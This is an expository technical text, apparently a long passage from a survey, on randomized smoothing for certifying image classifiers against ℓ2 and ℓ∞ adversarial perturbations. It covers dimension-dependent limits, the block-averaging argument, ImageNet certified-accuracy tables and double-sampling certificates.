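The formula comes from considering the worst base classifier consistent with these votes. When an attacker moves the image by δ, the Gaussian cloud of noisy copies moves by δ too. The vote count establishes only that the region where the base classifier returns the winning label contains a share p1 of the old cloud. The worst such region contains the smallest share of the new cloud.

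The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result about telling two distributions apart, shows that this region consists of the points most probable under the old cloud relative to the new one. For two Gaussian clouds of equal width, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst region is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary that is perpendicular to δ and lies a distance σΦ⁻¹(p1) from the image. If the attacker moves the image by that distance, the new centre lies on the boundary and the vote is a tie.

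A base classifier can have a flat boundary. Cohen and colleagues concluded that the radius R is the best possible, because for any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has the same vote shares on the original image and loses its majority on the perturbed one.

### Dividing by a power of the dimension

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms belong to a family:

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + … + |δ_d|ᵖ)^(1/p).

As p grows, the largest changes count for more, and ℓ∞ is the limit. If all d changes have the same size c, the ℓp norm is c·d^(1/p) and the ℓ2 norm is c·d^(1/2). Perturbations of this kind have the greatest ℓ2 length for a given ℓp norm when p is above 2, so

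‖δ‖₂ ≤ d^(1/2 − 1/p)·‖δ‖ₚ.

A Gaussian certificate of ℓ2 radius R therefore covers every perturbation with an ℓp norm below

rₚ = R / d^(1/2 − 1/p).

The divisor applied to the ℓ2 radius is 1 for ℓ2, the fourth root of d for ℓ4 and √d for ℓ∞. For a 224×224 RGB image, an ℓ2 radius of 1 becomes an ℓ4 radius of 0.051 and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0026.

The certificate cannot cover a larger ℓ∞ box, because the box's corners would lie outside the ℓ2 ball. Cohen and colleagues showed that for each such corner there is a base classifier that fails there. Two simple classifiers illustrate this failure.

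The first classifier checks only whether a single value in the image is above 1/2. Suppose that value is 1 and σ is 0.25. The classifier then assigns the same label to 97.7% of noisy copies, and the certified ℓ2 radius is 0.5. At 224×224, dividing this radius by 388 gives a certified ℓ∞ radius of a third of a grey level, but an ℓ∞ attacker would actually have to change the value by more than 127 grey levels to change the label.

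The second classifier adds up all 150,528 values and compares the total with a threshold. With a suitable threshold, it has exactly the same vote shares on this image as the first, but changing every value by a third of a grey level is enough to reach its decision boundary. The certificate depends only on the vote shares, so it must be small enough to hold for the second classifier too.

### Independent noise of any shape

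Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms as well as Gaussian noise suits ℓ2. They were right about the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute changes. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) replaced Laplace noise with uniform noise and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 40% to 49% at an ℓ1 radius of 1. This gave reason to hope that some other noise would bring a similar improvement for ℓ∞.

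Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, showed that no noise of the usual kind can improve on the factor √d. They assumed that every value receives independent noise from the same symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. If p1 is at least 1/2, any certificate based on p1 and p2 then has a radius of at most

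σ / (2√2·d^(1/2 − 1/p)) · (1/√(1 − p1) + 1/√p2).

The power of d is the same as in the Gaussian certificate. The proof uses the second of the two simple classifiers, which depends only on the sum of the values.

Measure all values relative to the image, so that the image itself sits at zero. The sum of the d noise values has a standard deviation of σ√d, not σd, because independent values partly cancel. Let the base classifier return class one if the sum is at most s1 and class two if it is at least s2, and choose these thresholds to produce the vote shares p1 and p2. Now let the attacker add the same small amount t to every value. This moves the sum by dt, and the two classes tie once dt reaches the midpoint of s1 and s2. No certificate can therefore extend beyond

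t = (s1 + s2)/(2d).

It remains to show that the thresholds are not too far out. Chebyshev's inequality limits how much probability any distribution can have far from its mean, and here it gives

s1 ≤ σ√d/√(2(1 − p1)) and s2 ≤ σ√d/√(2p2).

The theorem follows from substituting these into the expression for t and multiplying by d^(1/p), which is the ℓp norm of a shift by 1 in every value.

When an attacker shifts every input value in the same direction, the changes add up in the sum of the values, while the noise mostly cancels. For a 224×224 RGB image with σ = 1, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 388. Raising every value by 0.01 increases the sum by 1,505, or 3.9 standard deviations. At 32×32, the same change per value moves the sum by only 0.55 standard deviations.

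At the same σ and vote shares, this limit allows other noise to improve on the Gaussian radius by a factor of at most 1.7 when p1 is 0.9 and p2 is 0.1. The limit becomes loose for near-unanimous votes, reaching 22 times the Gaussian radius when all 100,000 copies agree. Kumar and colleagues therefore proved a second limit for generalized Gaussian noise, a family with density proportional to exp(−(|z|/b)^q) that includes Laplace noise at q = 1 and Gaussian noise at q = 2. For a unanimous vote, the second limit is 3.2 times the Gaussian radius, and neither limit's ratio to the Gaussian radius changes with d.

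Both limits depend on the vote shares, so a noise shape that interferes less with classification might raise p1 enough to compensate. Kumar and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by training a separate network for each noise shape and each σ. The shape made almost no difference to p1 at a given σ.

### Uniform noise does worse

Kumar and colleagues proved that box-shaped noise is a poor choice against an ℓ∞ attacker, even though the attacker's budget is also a box. If each value receives noise spread evenly between −b and b, the certified ℓ∞ radius is always below 2b/d, however the votes are split. For a fixed b, this limit shrinks as 1/d instead of 1/√d.

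The noisy copies fill a box of width 2b. After the attacker adds t to every value, the new box shares a fraction (1 − t/(2b))^d of its volume with the old one. At 32×32, a shift of 1% of the box's width leaves an overlap of less than one part in ten trillion. In the worst case, the base classifier assigns one class to the part of the old box outside the new one, and another class to the part of the new box outside the old one. Once the overlap falls to one half, even a unanimous vote before the shift doesn't guarantee a majority after it. This happens before t reaches 2b/d.

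With b = 1 at 224×224, the limit is about 1/300 of a grey level. Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation, 0.58, can certify up to 1.4 grey levels if the vote is unanimous.

Yang and colleagues reached a compatible conclusion by asking which shape of noise is best when the vote is close. For ℓ∞ attacks, the best shape is a complicated many-sided solid. In high dimension, a sphere approximates this solid well, but a cube does not. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, spherical noise also certified more images against ℓ∞ attacks than cubical noise.

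Kumar and colleagues also considered noise spread evenly over an ℓ1 ball, where the absolute changes add up to at most b. The limit is again 2b/d, this time for every ℓp norm, and the proof shifts just one value. They describe this as an even stronger limit, but that depends on holding b fixed. Because the total change is capped at b, the noise on each of the d values has a standard deviation σ of only about √2·b/d. The limit is therefore about 1.4σ at every image size, so it is little help in working out how much noise an ℓ∞ certificate needs.

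### Any noise that must work for every classifier

The noise on neighbouring pixels need not be independent, and correlating it might avoid this shrinkage. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the independence assumption. They asked what properties the noise must have for smoothing to protect every possible base classifier at every image where the winning label leads the runner-up by more than a score gap g = p1 − p2.

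The first step is to show that no allowed perturbation may change the noise distribution much. The measure of change is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set. If smoothing protects every base classifier at gap g, the distance between the noise and the shifted noise is at most g.

To see why, let q be the probability that the shifted noise lands in some set S, and suppose the original noise lands in S with probability greater than q + g. Suppose also that the base classifier chooses randomly between two labels, returning the first with probability 1 − q/2 inside S and (1 − q)/2 outside. On the shifted image, the first label gets exactly half the votes. On the original image, it leads by more than g. The certificate would therefore cover a perturbation that produces a tie, which contradicts the assumption.

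The second step turns this into a minimum amount of noise. Along a single direction, we can divide the line into intervals of length a, so that a shift of length a carries each interval onto the next. Blum and colleagues show that the probabilities of the noise falling in any two intervals differ by at most g. Intervals far from the centre have almost no probability, so no interval can have more than g. The noise must therefore spread over a distance comparable to a, and further if g is small.

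An ℓ∞ budget ε allows shifts of length ε√d towards the corners of the box. Blum and colleagues construct more than d/2 mutually perpendicular shifts within the budget, each at least ε√(d/2) long. The noise has to spread out along all of them at once. By Pythagoras' theorem the squared amounts add up, and the mean squared noise per value, averaged over the image, must be at least

(ε²d/800)·(1 − g)/g².

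The noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d, and the noise level in proportion to √d. Concentrating the noise in a few pixels does not avoid this growth. Blum and colleagues remove the noisiest value, apply the same argument to the rest, and repeat. Even after they remove 99% of the values, the noisiest one left must have at least 1% of the mean square in the formula, and so at least a tenth of the noise level.

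Gaussian noise with σ proportional to ε√d meets the requirement, so the growth rate is right even though the constant 800 is far from exact. Blum and colleagues conclude that dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d, as Salman and colleagues did, is almost the best smoothing can do against ℓ∞ attacks.

### Noise that changes with the image

Yang and colleagues point out that a lower limit on noise is only indirect evidence, because it does not say what happens to accuracy. Their own theorem deals with accuracy directly, and also allows the noise distribution to differ from one image to another. They call a smoothing scheme useful if it meets two conditions:

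- **Robustness.** If a label has a vote share of at least 1/2 + s at some input, it keeps at least half the votes at every input within distance ε.
- **Accuracy.** For any two inputs at least 1 apart, some base classifier has vote shares that differ by at least ℓ between them.

For a fixed and sufficiently small ratio s/ℓ, the ℓ∞ radius ε is provably at most a constant times 1/√d. Gaussian noise reaches this rate.

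The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to distributions of noisy copies, with total variation as the distance between distributions. The map must keep nearby images close together for robustness and distant ones apart for accuracy. This is difficult under the ℓ∞ norm. If d perturbations each change a different value by 1, up or down, their sum has an ℓ2 length of √d but an ℓ∞ size of only 1. Total variation behaves more like the ℓ2 norm, in that many separate steps usually add up to a long distance. Any map into such a space must therefore distort ℓ∞ distances by a factor that grows like √d. The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it gives the growth rate but no figure for a particular image size.

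### The noise needed for 8/255 at 224×224

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 at 224×224 allows perturbations with an ℓ2 length of up to 12.2, so a Gaussian certificate needs a radius R of about 12.2 to cover them. The table gives the σ required at this resolution and for the same budget on smaller images. The first column is the confidence limit for the winning label's vote share.

| Vote share | 32×32 | 64×64 | 224×224 |
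|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.75 | 2.58 | 5.16 | 18.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.36 | 2.71 | 9.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 5.23 |
| 0.99993 (100,000 unanimous votes) | 0.46 | 0.91 | 3.19 |

With 100,000 copies and a failure rate of 0.001, σ must therefore be about 3.2 even in the most favourable case. Pixel values range only from 0 (black) to 1 (white), so a typical noise value is several times larger than any difference between two pixels, and about 88% of the noisy values fall outside the range. Keeping σ at 1 would require a unanimous vote from more than 10³⁴ copies, which is infeasible.

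The networks that Salman and colleagues trained fell short of this. On CIFAR-10, they certified 24% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75, just enough for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On ImageNet, they certified 17% at a radius of 3.5, the largest they report. At 224×224, that radius covers an ℓ∞ budget of 2.3 grey levels. They certified 28% at a radius of 2, which is enough for a budget of 1/255. The conversion is therefore still useful on full-size photographs for very small ℓ∞ budgets.

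The theorems leave open whether another kind of noise could certify 8/255 with a lower σ. The next table gives each limit for the same budget, again at 224×224. The first row is the noise that suffices for a Gaussian certificate. The other rows are lower limits, below which no certificate is possible under the theorem's assumptions.

| Noise | σ at a vote share of 0.75 | σ at 100,000 unanimous votes |
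|---|---:|---:|
| Gaussian (sufficient) | 18.0 | 3.19 |
| Generalized Gaussian | 8.6 | 0.98 |
| Any independent, symmetric noise | 8.6 | 0.14 |
| Uniform on a box | 1,363 | 1,363 |
| Any noise at all | 0.61 | 0.005 |

The last row uses the limit of Blum and colleagues. A vote share of 0.75 against 0.25 gives a score gap of 0.5, so the required noise level is 12.2 × √(0.5/(800 × 0.25)), or about 0.6, which is within the range that Cohen and colleagues used on ImageNet. Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, and their limit constrains the noise very little as the gap approaches 1. Their theorem is therefore strong evidence about how the noise must grow with d, but it does not rule out a certificate for 8/255 at this image size. For independent noise, the limits of Kumar and colleagues are much more restrictive, at least for votes that are not close to unanimous.

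### What the theorems assume

All these limits apply to certificates that use only the vote shares at the image. Such a certificate must hold for every base classifier with those shares, including ones nobody would train, such as the threshold on the sum or the biased coin. Kumar et al. and Yang et al. both note that a certificate using more information about the base classifier could be larger.

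The theorems restrict C, the certified accuracy, for one kind of proof. They do not restrict R*, the best robust accuracy that any classifier could reach, so they do not show that ℓ∞ robustness is impossible. The classifier that reads a single value withstands changes of up to 127 grey levels at any resolution, although its vote-based certificate at 224×224 covers a third of one level.

Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, found evidence that trained networks are not the worst case either. They took CIFAR-10 networks smoothed with uniform noise in an ℓ2 ball and made the ball slightly larger. If the usual certificate were the best possible for an image, the correct label's vote share would have to fall, but it rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. The certificates for those images are therefore too small, though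 the test does not measure by how much.

A further assumption is that the required noise eventually drowns out the useful information in the image. Blum and colleagues expect this, but their theorem does not prove it. Yang and colleagues include an accuracy condition that they call very mild. However, it applies to any two inputs whose ℓ∞ distance is at least 1, including two photographs that are identical except for one value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. Gaussian noise with σ = 3.2 hides that difference almost completely, since no base classifier's vote share could differ by more than 12 percentage points between the two.

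An image classifier does not need to tell such a pair apart. Photographs of different objects usually differ in many thousands of values, and noise that hides any one of these differences may leave the overall pattern visible. The theorems therefore allow σ to grow with √d without destroying accuracy, provided that larger images tolerate more noise.

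## Whether smoothing noise can rise with resolution

A Gaussian-smoothed classifier has a certified ℓ∞ radius of σ·Φ⁻¹(p1)/√d. If σ can grow in proportion to √d while the winning label keeps its vote share p1, the radius is the same at every image size. Cohen and colleagues argued that larger images allow this. They added noise with σ = 0.5 to a hummingbird photograph at 56×56 and at 224×224. The bird is easy to recognize in the large noisy picture but not in the small one. Each pixel of the small picture corresponds to sixteen in the large one, and averaging those sixteen cancels most of their independent noise.

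### Averaging away the extra noise

Cohen and colleagues formalized this observation by proving that any smoothed classifier for small images, with base classifier f′ and noise level σ′, has a smoothed counterpart for images of twice the height and width. The counterpart gives each large image x the same label that the original gives x′, the small image made by averaging every 2×2 block of x. Its certified ℓ2 radius at x is twice the original's radius at x′.

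The proof constructs the new classifier:

1. Let the new base classifier f average each 2×2 block of its input and pass the result to f′. Smooth f with noise of level σ = 2σ′.
2. Each value of the averaged image then contains the mean of four independent noise values, each with variance (2σ′)² = 4σ′². The variance of the mean is a quarter of that, σ′². The blocks do not overlap, so the averaged noise values are still independent of one another.
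3. Averaging a noisy copy of x therefore gives the same distribution as adding noise of level σ′ directly to x′. The vote shares of f at x equal those of f′ at x′, and so the labels agree.
4. Since p1 is the same and σ has doubled, the certified radius doubles.

If the small image has d′ values and a certified ℓ2 radius of R′, the large one has 4d′ values and a radius of 2R′. Its ℓ∞ radius is 2R′/√(4d′) = R′/√d′, the same as the small image's. With b×b blocks, the noise level, the ℓ2 radius and √d all grow by a factor of b, so the ℓ∞ radius still doesn't change.

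At 224×224, 8/255 requires a σ of about 3.2, but averaging over 7×7 blocks gives a 32×32 image with a noise level of only 0.46. On CIFAR-10, whose images are also 32×32, Cohen and colleagues still classified 66% of test images correctly at σ = 0.5.

The required noise therefore need not obscure the useful information in a large image, contrary to what Blum and colleagues expected. It can dominate every pixel value while the classifier remains exactly as accurate as it was on small images. The theorem shows that, against ℓ∞ attacks, smoothing can do at least as well on large images as on their averaged versions. It does not guarantee an improvement, because the constructed classifier discards all detail finer than a block. A classifier that used this detail might do better, but it would have to extract it from noise that has not been averaged away.

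### CIFAR-10 at other sizes

A trained network may not find the averaging strategy by itself. Blum and colleagues in effect tested this by enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32×32 to 48×48 and 64×64 and training a 110-layer network at each size with TRADES, a form of adversarial training. In proportion to the image height, they raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, and the ℓ2 perturbations used in training from 0.435 to 0.87. The three curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar. With the 32×32 settings, they certified 62.6% of test images at 2/255.

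Blum and colleagues took the similarity as support for their theorem that the radius is tied to σ/√d. But the formula for Gaussian certificates already makes the radius proportional to σ/√d, and with 100,000 copies the largest possible radius is 2.1 grey levels at all three sizes. The experiment could therefore test only whether the votes would change, and they barely did. This is better evidence that networks can tolerate noise that grows with √d, at least on enlarged images, which contain many nearly identical pixels and no new detail.

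Kumar and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to 16×16 and 8×8, so their larger images contained more detail than the smaller ones. They added noise after shrinking, then copied pixels to bring every image back to 32×32, so that they could use networks with the same number of parameters at every resolution. At a fixed σ of 0.12, the base classifier became more accurate on noisy images as resolution rose. For ℓp norms with p above 2, the certified radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by a power of the input dimension d. The ℓ2 radius of the median test image grew enough to outweigh this division, so the certified ℓp radius also increased with resolution.

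For the ℓ∞ norm, going from 8×8 to 32×32 multiplies √d by four, so at a fixed σ, Φ⁻¹(p1) must grow at least fourfold to keep the certified radius from shrinking. A rise in the vote share from 0.60 to 0.85 is enough. Higher vote shares cannot compensate indefinitely, so beyond some image size σ has to rise as well. At σ = 0.12 and 224×224, even 100,000 matching votes certify a radius of only 0.3 of a grey level.

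Their experimental details suggest that smoothing noise can rise with resolution. They trained classifiers at σ = 0.12, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The highest of these levels at which the median image could be certified was 0.12 at 8×8, 0.25 at 16×16 and 0.5 at 32×32. This level doubled each time the image height doubled, as the cancellation requires. However, the tested levels are far apart, so the noise tolerance could have grown between about twofold and eightfold from the smallest images to the largest.

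### From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet

The cancellation largely fails when the larger images come with a harder task. Kumar and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with full-size ImageNet at σ = 0.25, using the certificates that Cohen and colleagues had released for ImageNet. The median ℓ2 radius was not much larger on ImageNet, so the ℓ∞ radius fell almost in proportion to the formula's 1/√d. In the tables of Cohen and colleagues, the median ℓ2 radius at this noise level is about 0.4 on CIFAR-10 and just under 0.5 on ImageNet. Dividing by √d gives ℓ∞ radii of 1.8 and 0.3 grey levels.

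The explanation Kumar and colleagues offer is that people collect high-resolution datasets for tasks that they could not do well at low resolution. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a pattern changes n values in the image by an amount c each. A classifier that adds up those values, with the right signs, receives a signal of cn against noise of σ√n. The pattern therefore stands out by

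c√n/σ

standard deviations. Doubling the image's height quadruples n for any pattern that was already visible in the small image, which leaves room to double σ. A pattern that only the larger image can show has no such reserve, because it covers few pixels even there. At σ = 3.2, a patch that differs from its surroundings by 0.2 in all three colours must measure about 28×28 pixels to stand out by three standard deviations. That is plenty for the outline of a bird in a 224×224 photograph, but not for the markings that separate two similar species.

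This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate it. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments differ in number of classes, training data and networks, as well as in resolution. Kumar and colleagues also kept σ fixed, while Cohen and colleagues argue that it should rise with resolution. A cleaner test would smooth the same ImageNet photographs at several sizes, with σ proportional to image height.

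Published results at higher noise levels show how far ImageNet classifiers are from the required tolerance. If tolerance had risen sevenfold along with √d, noise of σ = 1 at 224×224 would do no more damage than σ = 0.14 at 32×32. Cohen and colleagues found that raising σ from 0.25 to 1 reduced accuracy by about a third on ImageNet and by only slightly more on CIFAR-10, where it fell from 77% to 47%. ImageNet classifiers do slightly better when measured by certified accuracy. Cohen and colleagues certified 29% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, while certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 reaches the same level at a radius of about 0.8. The radius at equal certified accuracy was thus about 1.8 times as large on ImageNet, but keeping the ℓ∞ radius constant required a factor of seven.

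### Certified accuracy on full-size ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues tested ℓ2 radii of 1.5 and 3, very close to the 1.52 and 3.04 that budgets of 1/255 and 2/255 require at 224×224. They certified 29% of images at 1.5, with σ = 0.5, and 12% at 3, with σ = 1. Their sample had 500 images, so the first figure has a standard error of about two percentage points. Salman and colleagues' classifiers did better later that year, with at least 28% at 1/255 and at least 17% at 2/255.

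Many newer methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier. In the version introduced by Carlini and colleagues, a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise from images) cleans each noisy copy in a single step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The two networks together count as one base classifier, so the smoothing theorem applies unchanged. Like block averaging, the denoiser combines information from many pixels to estimate each one, but it does so less crudely because it uses learned knowledge of images.

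*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) tested this pipeline on ImageNet with a denoiser of 552 million parameters and a classifier of 305 million. It compared the pipeline with two methods that choose the noise level for each image, the earlier Multiscale and the paper's own, which uses a second smoothed network to choose the level. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly and certified at each ℓ2 radius, next to the 2019 results. At 224×224, a radius of 1.5 covers a change of 0.99 grey levels in every colour channel of every pixel, and a radius of 2 covers a change of 1.31.

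| Method | σ | Radius 0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 57 | 29 | 0 |
| Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 44 | 26 | 19 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 0.5 | 74.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Denoiser and classifier | 1.0 | 56.0 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Multiscale | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At equal σ, the denoising pipeline improves accuracy without an attack by 12 to 17 points but certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 by only 3 to 6. At a radius of 2, every newer method in the table is below the 28% that Salman and colleagues reached in 2019.

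Part of the weakness at large radii comes from using too few noisy copies. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 per image, a tenth as many as Cohen and colleagues, which limits the radius to 3.2σ, or 1.60 at σ = 0.5. Certifying the radius of 1.52 needed for 1/255 requires at least 9,998 of the 10,000 copies to receive the correct label. More copies would relax this requirement, but denoising them takes a lot of compute. Lei, Berner and colleagues (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025) measured 52 minutes per ImageNet photograph with 10,000 copies for one method that denoises in many steps.

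The conversion to grey levels also depends on the resolution at which the noise is added. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025), which follows the same pipeline, describes the denoiser as a 256×256 model. If the noise is added at that size, √d is 443 instead of the 388 at 224×224, and a budget of 1/255 requires a radius of 1.74. With 10,000 copies, the classifier at σ = 0.5, which has the best result at a radius of 1.5, could then certify nothing at 1/255. The classifier at σ = 1 would certify between 24.0% and 29.4%, no better than the 2019 results.

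The pipeline's results differ between datasets much as the earlier ones did. At σ = 0.5, Sun and colleagues found an accuracy of 73.5% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet, and at σ = 1 they found 48.0% and 56.0%. Certified accuracy is 34.8% at a radius of 1.5 for the ImageNet pipeline and at about 0.84 for the denoiser on CIFAR-10. The ratio is again about 1.8, although these networks are far larger than those of 2019. Better models have increased the certified radius on both datasets but have not brought ImageNet noticeably closer to the growth that a constant ℓ∞ radius would need.

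Lei and colleagues made more progress at large radii by dropping the separate denoiser. They first trained a network to produce similar internal representations for versions of an image at neighbouring noise levels, then fine-tuned it to classify noisy images in a single pass. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy exceeded that of the denoising pipeline by 5.3% on average and by up to 11.6% at larger radii, with about 1/85 of the computation. If these gains are percentage points, and the pipeline's accuracy at a radius of 1.5 was close to the 34.8% in the table, the new method would certify at most about 46% at that radius. For a 224×224 image, a radius of 1.5 corresponds to changing every pixel value by almost 1/255.

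Budgets of 2/255 and above remain much harder. The table stops at a radius of 2, but certified accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so none of the methods Sun and colleagues tested can exceed 25.2% at a radius of 3. Certifying 8/255 would require far more noise than researchers normally use on ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* tests noise levels up to σ = 2. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image received the same label, σ = 2 would certify only 5.0 grey levels at 224×224, or 4.4 at 256×256.

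## Ways round the dimension limits of smoothing

Better networks increase the share of noisy copies that receive the right label, but the certificate still depends only on that share. Researchers have tried to improve on this by collecting more information about the base classifier, adding noise in a smaller space, or giving each image its own noise level. Kumari, Bhardwaj and Jindal (2023) surveyed the field in *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* and found many theoretical studies of the dimension limits but few practical remedies. Some of the remedies address a limit that looks worse than those in the ℓ∞ theorems, because it seems to shrink ℓ2 certificates too.

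### An ℓ2 limit that depends on the length of the noise

Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, considered any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. If the winning label has a vote share of p1, they proved that the certified ℓ2 radius satisfies

r < (5/√d)·Ψ⁻¹(p1/(1 − 5×10⁻⁷)),

where Ψ⁻¹(s) is the radius of the ball that contains a share s of the noise. This seems to contradict the Gaussian certificate, σ·Φ⁻¹(p1), which does not contain d.

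The limit and the Gaussian certificate are consistent because Ψ⁻¹ grows with √d. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, which is 388σ at 224×224, and 99.9% of noise vectors are shorter than 390.2σ. For a vote share of 0.999, the limit is therefore 5.03σ, while the Gaussian certificate is 3.09σ. At 32×32, the limit is 5.2σ and the certificate is still 3.09σ.

The limit shrinks as the dimension d grows only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. Wu and colleagues plotted this case, with σ = 1/√d. For a 224×224 image, this gives noise of about two thirds of a grey level per value, far less than anyone uses in practice. If σ is fixed instead, the limit is about 5σ at any image size.

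The proof takes a ball of radius ρ around the image and keeps only the slice within 5ρ/√d of a hyperplane through the centre. In high dimension, this slice contains all but about one part in two million of the ball. The winning label therefore gets almost as many votes from a base classifier that returns it only inside the slice as from one that returns it throughout the ball. If the attacker moves the image by 5ρ/√d at right angles to the hyperplane, the new centre lies on the face of the slice, and at least half the noisy copies fall outside the slice.

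For noise that is equally likely in every direction, Wu and colleagues extended the limit to other ℓp norms by replacing 5/√d with 5/d^(1 − 1/p). With Gaussian noise, the ℓ∞ limit is about 5σ/√d. Their result proves the known loss with dimension for a family of distributions whose values need not be independent.

### Counting votes under a second kind of noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, count votes not only under the smoothing noise but also under a probing noise, which has no influence on the smoothed classifier's answers. On ImageNet, the probing noise is the smoothing noise restricted to vectors shorter than a chosen length T. They certify an image as follows:

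1. Draw 50,000 copies with each kind of noise and compute a confidence interval for the correct label's vote share under each. Each interval may fail with a probability of 0.05%, which keeps the total at the usual 0.1%.
2. For a trial radius r, look for the worst base classifier consistent with both vote shares, meaning the one that gives the correct label the fewest votes after a shift of length r. Li and colleagues reduce this search to finding two numbers by repeated halving, with one-dimensional integrals.
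3. If the correct label keeps more than half the votes, try a larger radius. Otherwise, try a smaller one.

The second vote share rules out some of the bad base classifiers that the ordinary certificate has to allow for. Li and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a single probing noise gives the smoothed classifier's true robust radius if it is confined to exactly the region where the base classifier returns one of the labels. Nobody knows how to find that region for a neural network, so they use the ball of radius T instead.

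The shape of the smoothing noise matters as well. Gaussian noise in high dimension lies in a thin shell: at 224×224 with σ = 1, 80% of noise vectors have lengths between 387.1 and 388.9. Li and colleagues use a density proportional to

‖z‖^(−2k)·exp(−‖z‖²/(2σ′²)), with σ′² = σ²d/(d − 2k),

where k is slightly below d/2. The mean squared length is still σ²d, but the lengths vary much more. With their ImageNet setting, k = d/2 − 4, 80% of the vectors have lengths between 256 and 501. They call this a generalized Gaussian, but Kumar and colleagues used that name for a different family, so "wide-shell noise" is clearer.

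The variation in length allows a larger certificate. Suppose the base classifier is right everywhere within a distance σ√d of the image. In high dimension, a random noise vector is nearly perpendicular to the attacker's shift of length r, so by Pythagoras' theorem, adding noise of length L to the shifted image gives a copy about √(L² + r²) from the original. The vote on that copy is right if this distance is below σ√d. With wide-shell noise at the ImageNet setting, the median length is 0.96σ√d, so most votes stay right until r reaches about 0.29σ√d. With Gaussian noise, nearly every L is almost exactly σ√d, so a shift by any fixed fraction of σ√d pushes nearly all copies beyond that distance.

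Li and colleagues proved a more cautious version, in which the certified ℓ2 radius is at least 0.02σ√d for k between d/2 − 15 and d/2 and sufficiently large d. Dividing by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of at least 0.02σ, so under their assumption, double sampling removes the dimension from the ℓ∞ certificate without requiring σ to grow. They also proved that with ordinary Gaussian noise, no certification method could guarantee an ℓ2 radius proportional to √d from the same assumption.

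### How much the assumption demands

The theorem assumes that the base classifier is right with probability 1 on all noise shorter than T, where T is the length below which a fixed share of Gaussian noise falls. Its errors inside the ball of radius T must therefore have zero volume, which rules out even a tiny region of adversarial examples there. In high dimension, T is very close to σ√d whatever that share is.

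No classifier can meet this condition for images of different classes at the usual noise levels. At σ = 0.5 and a resolution of 224×224, T is about 194. Every photograph lies within that distance of the grey image whose values are all 1/2, so the balls of radius T around photographs with different labels always overlap.

For a budget of 8/255, the theorem's constant requires σ = 1.57, which gives T = 609. That exceeds 388, the longest distance between any two images of this size, so the base classifier would have to give every possible image the same label. The sharper figure of 0.29σ√d requires only σ = 0.11, which gives T ≈ 43. Even then, proving that the smoothed classifier is safe within 12.2 of an image means assuming that the base classifier is right almost everywhere within 43 of it.

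In practice, the condition can hold only approximately. Li and colleagues tested one ImageNet network on random noise of different lengths around 100 images and concluded that the network may satisfy the condition for a significant portion of them. But random noise can miss small regions of error. Even if the network classifies all 50,000 samples of the probing noise correctly, its error rate could still be up to 0.015%, and the certificate must hold even if those errors lie where they help the attacker most. When Li and colleagues included this uncertainty in simulations, it quickly suppressed the growth with √d. Double sampling still gave a larger radius than the ordinary certificate with the same noise, and more samples widened the gap.

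### What double sampling gains in practice

The table gives the percentage of ImageNet images certified at three ℓ2 radii. All three rows come from networks trained on noisy images without further refinements, and each entry is the best result over three noise levels. Radii of 1.5 and 3 are slightly too small to cover ℓ∞ budgets of 1/255 and 2/255, respectively.

| Noise and certificate | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
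|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian, ordinary certificate (Cohen and colleagues) | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Wide-shell, ordinary certificate | 21.4 | 13.7 | 3.6 |
| Wide-shell, double sampling | 23.3 | 18.7 | 5.7 |

Double sampling certifies two to five points more than the ordinary certificate when both use wide-shell noise. However, switching from Gaussian to wide-shell noise loses more than double sampling regains. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Gaussian noise with strong training methods and the ordinary certificate gives similar or slightly better results. They suggest that existing training methods suit the ordinary certificate and that new ones might suit theirs. Double sampling adds about 3 seconds per ImageNet image to the roughly 200 seconds needed for the votes.

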